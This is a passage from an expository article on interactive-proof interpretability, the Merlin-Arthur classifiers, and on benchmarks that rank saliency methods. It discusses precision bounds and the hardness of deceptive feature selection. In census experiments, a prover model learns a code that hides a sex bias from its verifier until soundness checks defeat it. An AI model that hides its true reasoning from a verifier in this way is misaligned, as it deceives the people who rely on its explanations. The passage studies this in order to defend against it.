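Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur answers with the matching class. This works for the 12 pictures that contain a single item and fails for the other two, so the error is 2/14, or 1/7. Every fish and every fruit appears in exactly one picture of each class, so someone who sees only the trout learns nothing about the class, and the precision is 0.5. The theorem still holds, because the features determine the class among the 12 pictures with a single item.

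Wäldchen and colleagues call the cause asymmetric feature correlation. The fruits all occur together in one class and separately in the other. A picture that contains any fruit is certain to contain the apple in the first class, but has a 1/6 probability of containing it in the second. The ratio of these probabilities, κ = 6, measures the asymmetry.

A second theorem includes κ and gives a bound for the full dataset. If the two classes are equally common and Morgana finds misleading features as reliably as Merlin finds helpful ones, it says

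precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − κε_s/(1 − ε_c + κε_s)

where ε_c is the shortfall in completeness and ε_s the shortfall in soundness. In the example both are 1/7, which gives a bound of 0.36, safely below the true 0.5. Ignoring the correlation by setting κ to 1 would give 0.71, which is wrong.

Nobody can yet calculate κ for a complex dataset. It can't exceed the largest number of features that a single input contains, but this limit is too large to be useful if any subset counts as a feature. If a feature is any ten of a board's 20 colours, the limit is 184,756. Even with perfect completeness, guaranteeing a precision of 0.9 would then require Morgana to succeed on fewer than one board in 1.6 million. The theorem also covers only two classes, while Connect Four has seven columns.

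*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) argues that such correlations are hard to exploit. Finding the least informative features that still give the required completeness and soundness is NP-hard. If a further conjecture holds, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to come within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the best deception, where m is the number of possible features. This is only mildly reassuring, because m^(1/8) is just 5.6 for a million features and the result concerns the hardest cases. Wäldchen notes that it doesn't rule out deception in practice.

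### What the experiments found

Wäldchen and colleagues used census data with 12 features to test whether Merlin could hide a bias. Arthur had to accept only men, and Merlin could send one feature per person. A penalty discouraged Merlin from sending the person's sex.

| Penalty | Soundness required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Merlin sends the person's sex |
| 3.5 | No | Merlin sends education for men and working hours for women |
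| 3.5 | At least 90% | Merlin sends the person's sex again |
| 10 | At least 90% | Merlin hides the person's sex, but accuracy falls to 0.45 |

The second row shows a learned code like L2X's, which the adversary made unusable. The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the data because both are closely related to sex. When the researchers kept these features, Merlin could legitimately use them to signal sex, since they are informative about it.

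They also compared the bound with measured precision on pairs of handwritten digits, 2 and 4 or 6 and 9. To measure precision, they counted the images that contained the same selected pixels. For example, one selection from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them fours. The bound was always below the measured precision. It was close when Merlin could send many pixels but very loose when he could send only a few, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the two digits. These results suggest that harmful correlations are weak in this data, but they provide little evidence about larger images or games.

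The approach trains a new classifier instead of explaining an existing one, so it can't replace the saliency methods in the tournament. But it does suggest an adversarial masker that chooses which half of the true colours to reveal to make the player lose. PI-50 would probably do badly against this masker, because PI-50 always has to choose a column and hiding a threat is often enough to cause a mistake. A fair test would need a player trained to abstain when it sees too little.

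### Whether the ranking holds elsewhere

The tournament used one game, one architecture and, apparently, one trained copy of PI-50. No published results show whether its ranking holds for another copy, architecture or game. Other studies have compared different methods on several tasks, and their rankings agree only in part.

Jethani and colleagues applied the same four methods to three artificial datasets and to handwritten digits and chest x-rays. The table ranks the methods by accuracy under EVAL-X. The last column comes from two radiologists, who ranked the selections for 50 x-rays.

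| Method | Artificial 1 | Artificial 2 | Artificial 3 | Digits | X-rays | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BASE-X | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| L2X | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| INVASE | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

REAL-X came first in every comparison. Part of its lead comes from its training, which closely mirrors the EVAL-X test, but the radiologists' judgement is independent of that. The order of the other three methods changed from task to task, partly because of noise. On the first artificial dataset, the top three were within 0.2 percentage points. On the x-rays, L2X led BASE-X by 2.3 points on 300 test images, where the standard error of each accuracy is about 2.9 points. An artificial task could therefore identify the clear winner in this study, but not the order of the rest.

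*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods on four games with numerical inputs and five of those methods on the screens of Breakout and Pong. One measure sets the features that a method ranks highest to zero and records how often the network still chooses the same action. When the seven methods are ranked by this measure in each of the four numerical games, the rank correlation between two games ranges from 0.04 (Cart Pole and Flappy Bird) to 0.77 (Lunar Lander and Cart Pole). Two unrelated rankings of seven methods reach a correlation of 0.71 or more about one time in 20, and only one of the six pairs of games did so.

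DeepSHAP is the only method that appears in both this benchmark and the Connect Four tournament. On the same measure, it ranked between second and fifth of seven methods in the numerical games and first of five on both Breakout and Pong. This roughly fits its good result in Connect Four, but one shared method isn't enough to confirm a ranking. *XRL-Bench* also didn't train its networks on masked inputs, and a zero means different things in different games. In Cart Pole, where the player balances a pole on a cart, zeros describe a centred cart with the pole upright and still. Some of the disagreement between games may therefore come from the test rather than the methods.

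The evidence from photographs is also mixed. SmoothGrad did worse than a plain gradient both in Connect Four and in ROAR's tests on photographs. Guided Backpropagation tied for first in Connect Four but did no better than a random ranking in ROAR. The two tests differ in too many ways for this comparison to show which result is more typical.

The network's architecture alone can change the ranking. Guided Backpropagation differs from a plain gradient only at rectified linear units, so in a network without them the two methods would produce the same map and Guided Backpropagation would lose its lead over the gradient.

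The easiest next step would be to repeat the tournament with several copies of PI-50 trained from different seeds, then with a different architecture, and then in Hex. These repeats would mainly test whether the same three groups of methods appear again.
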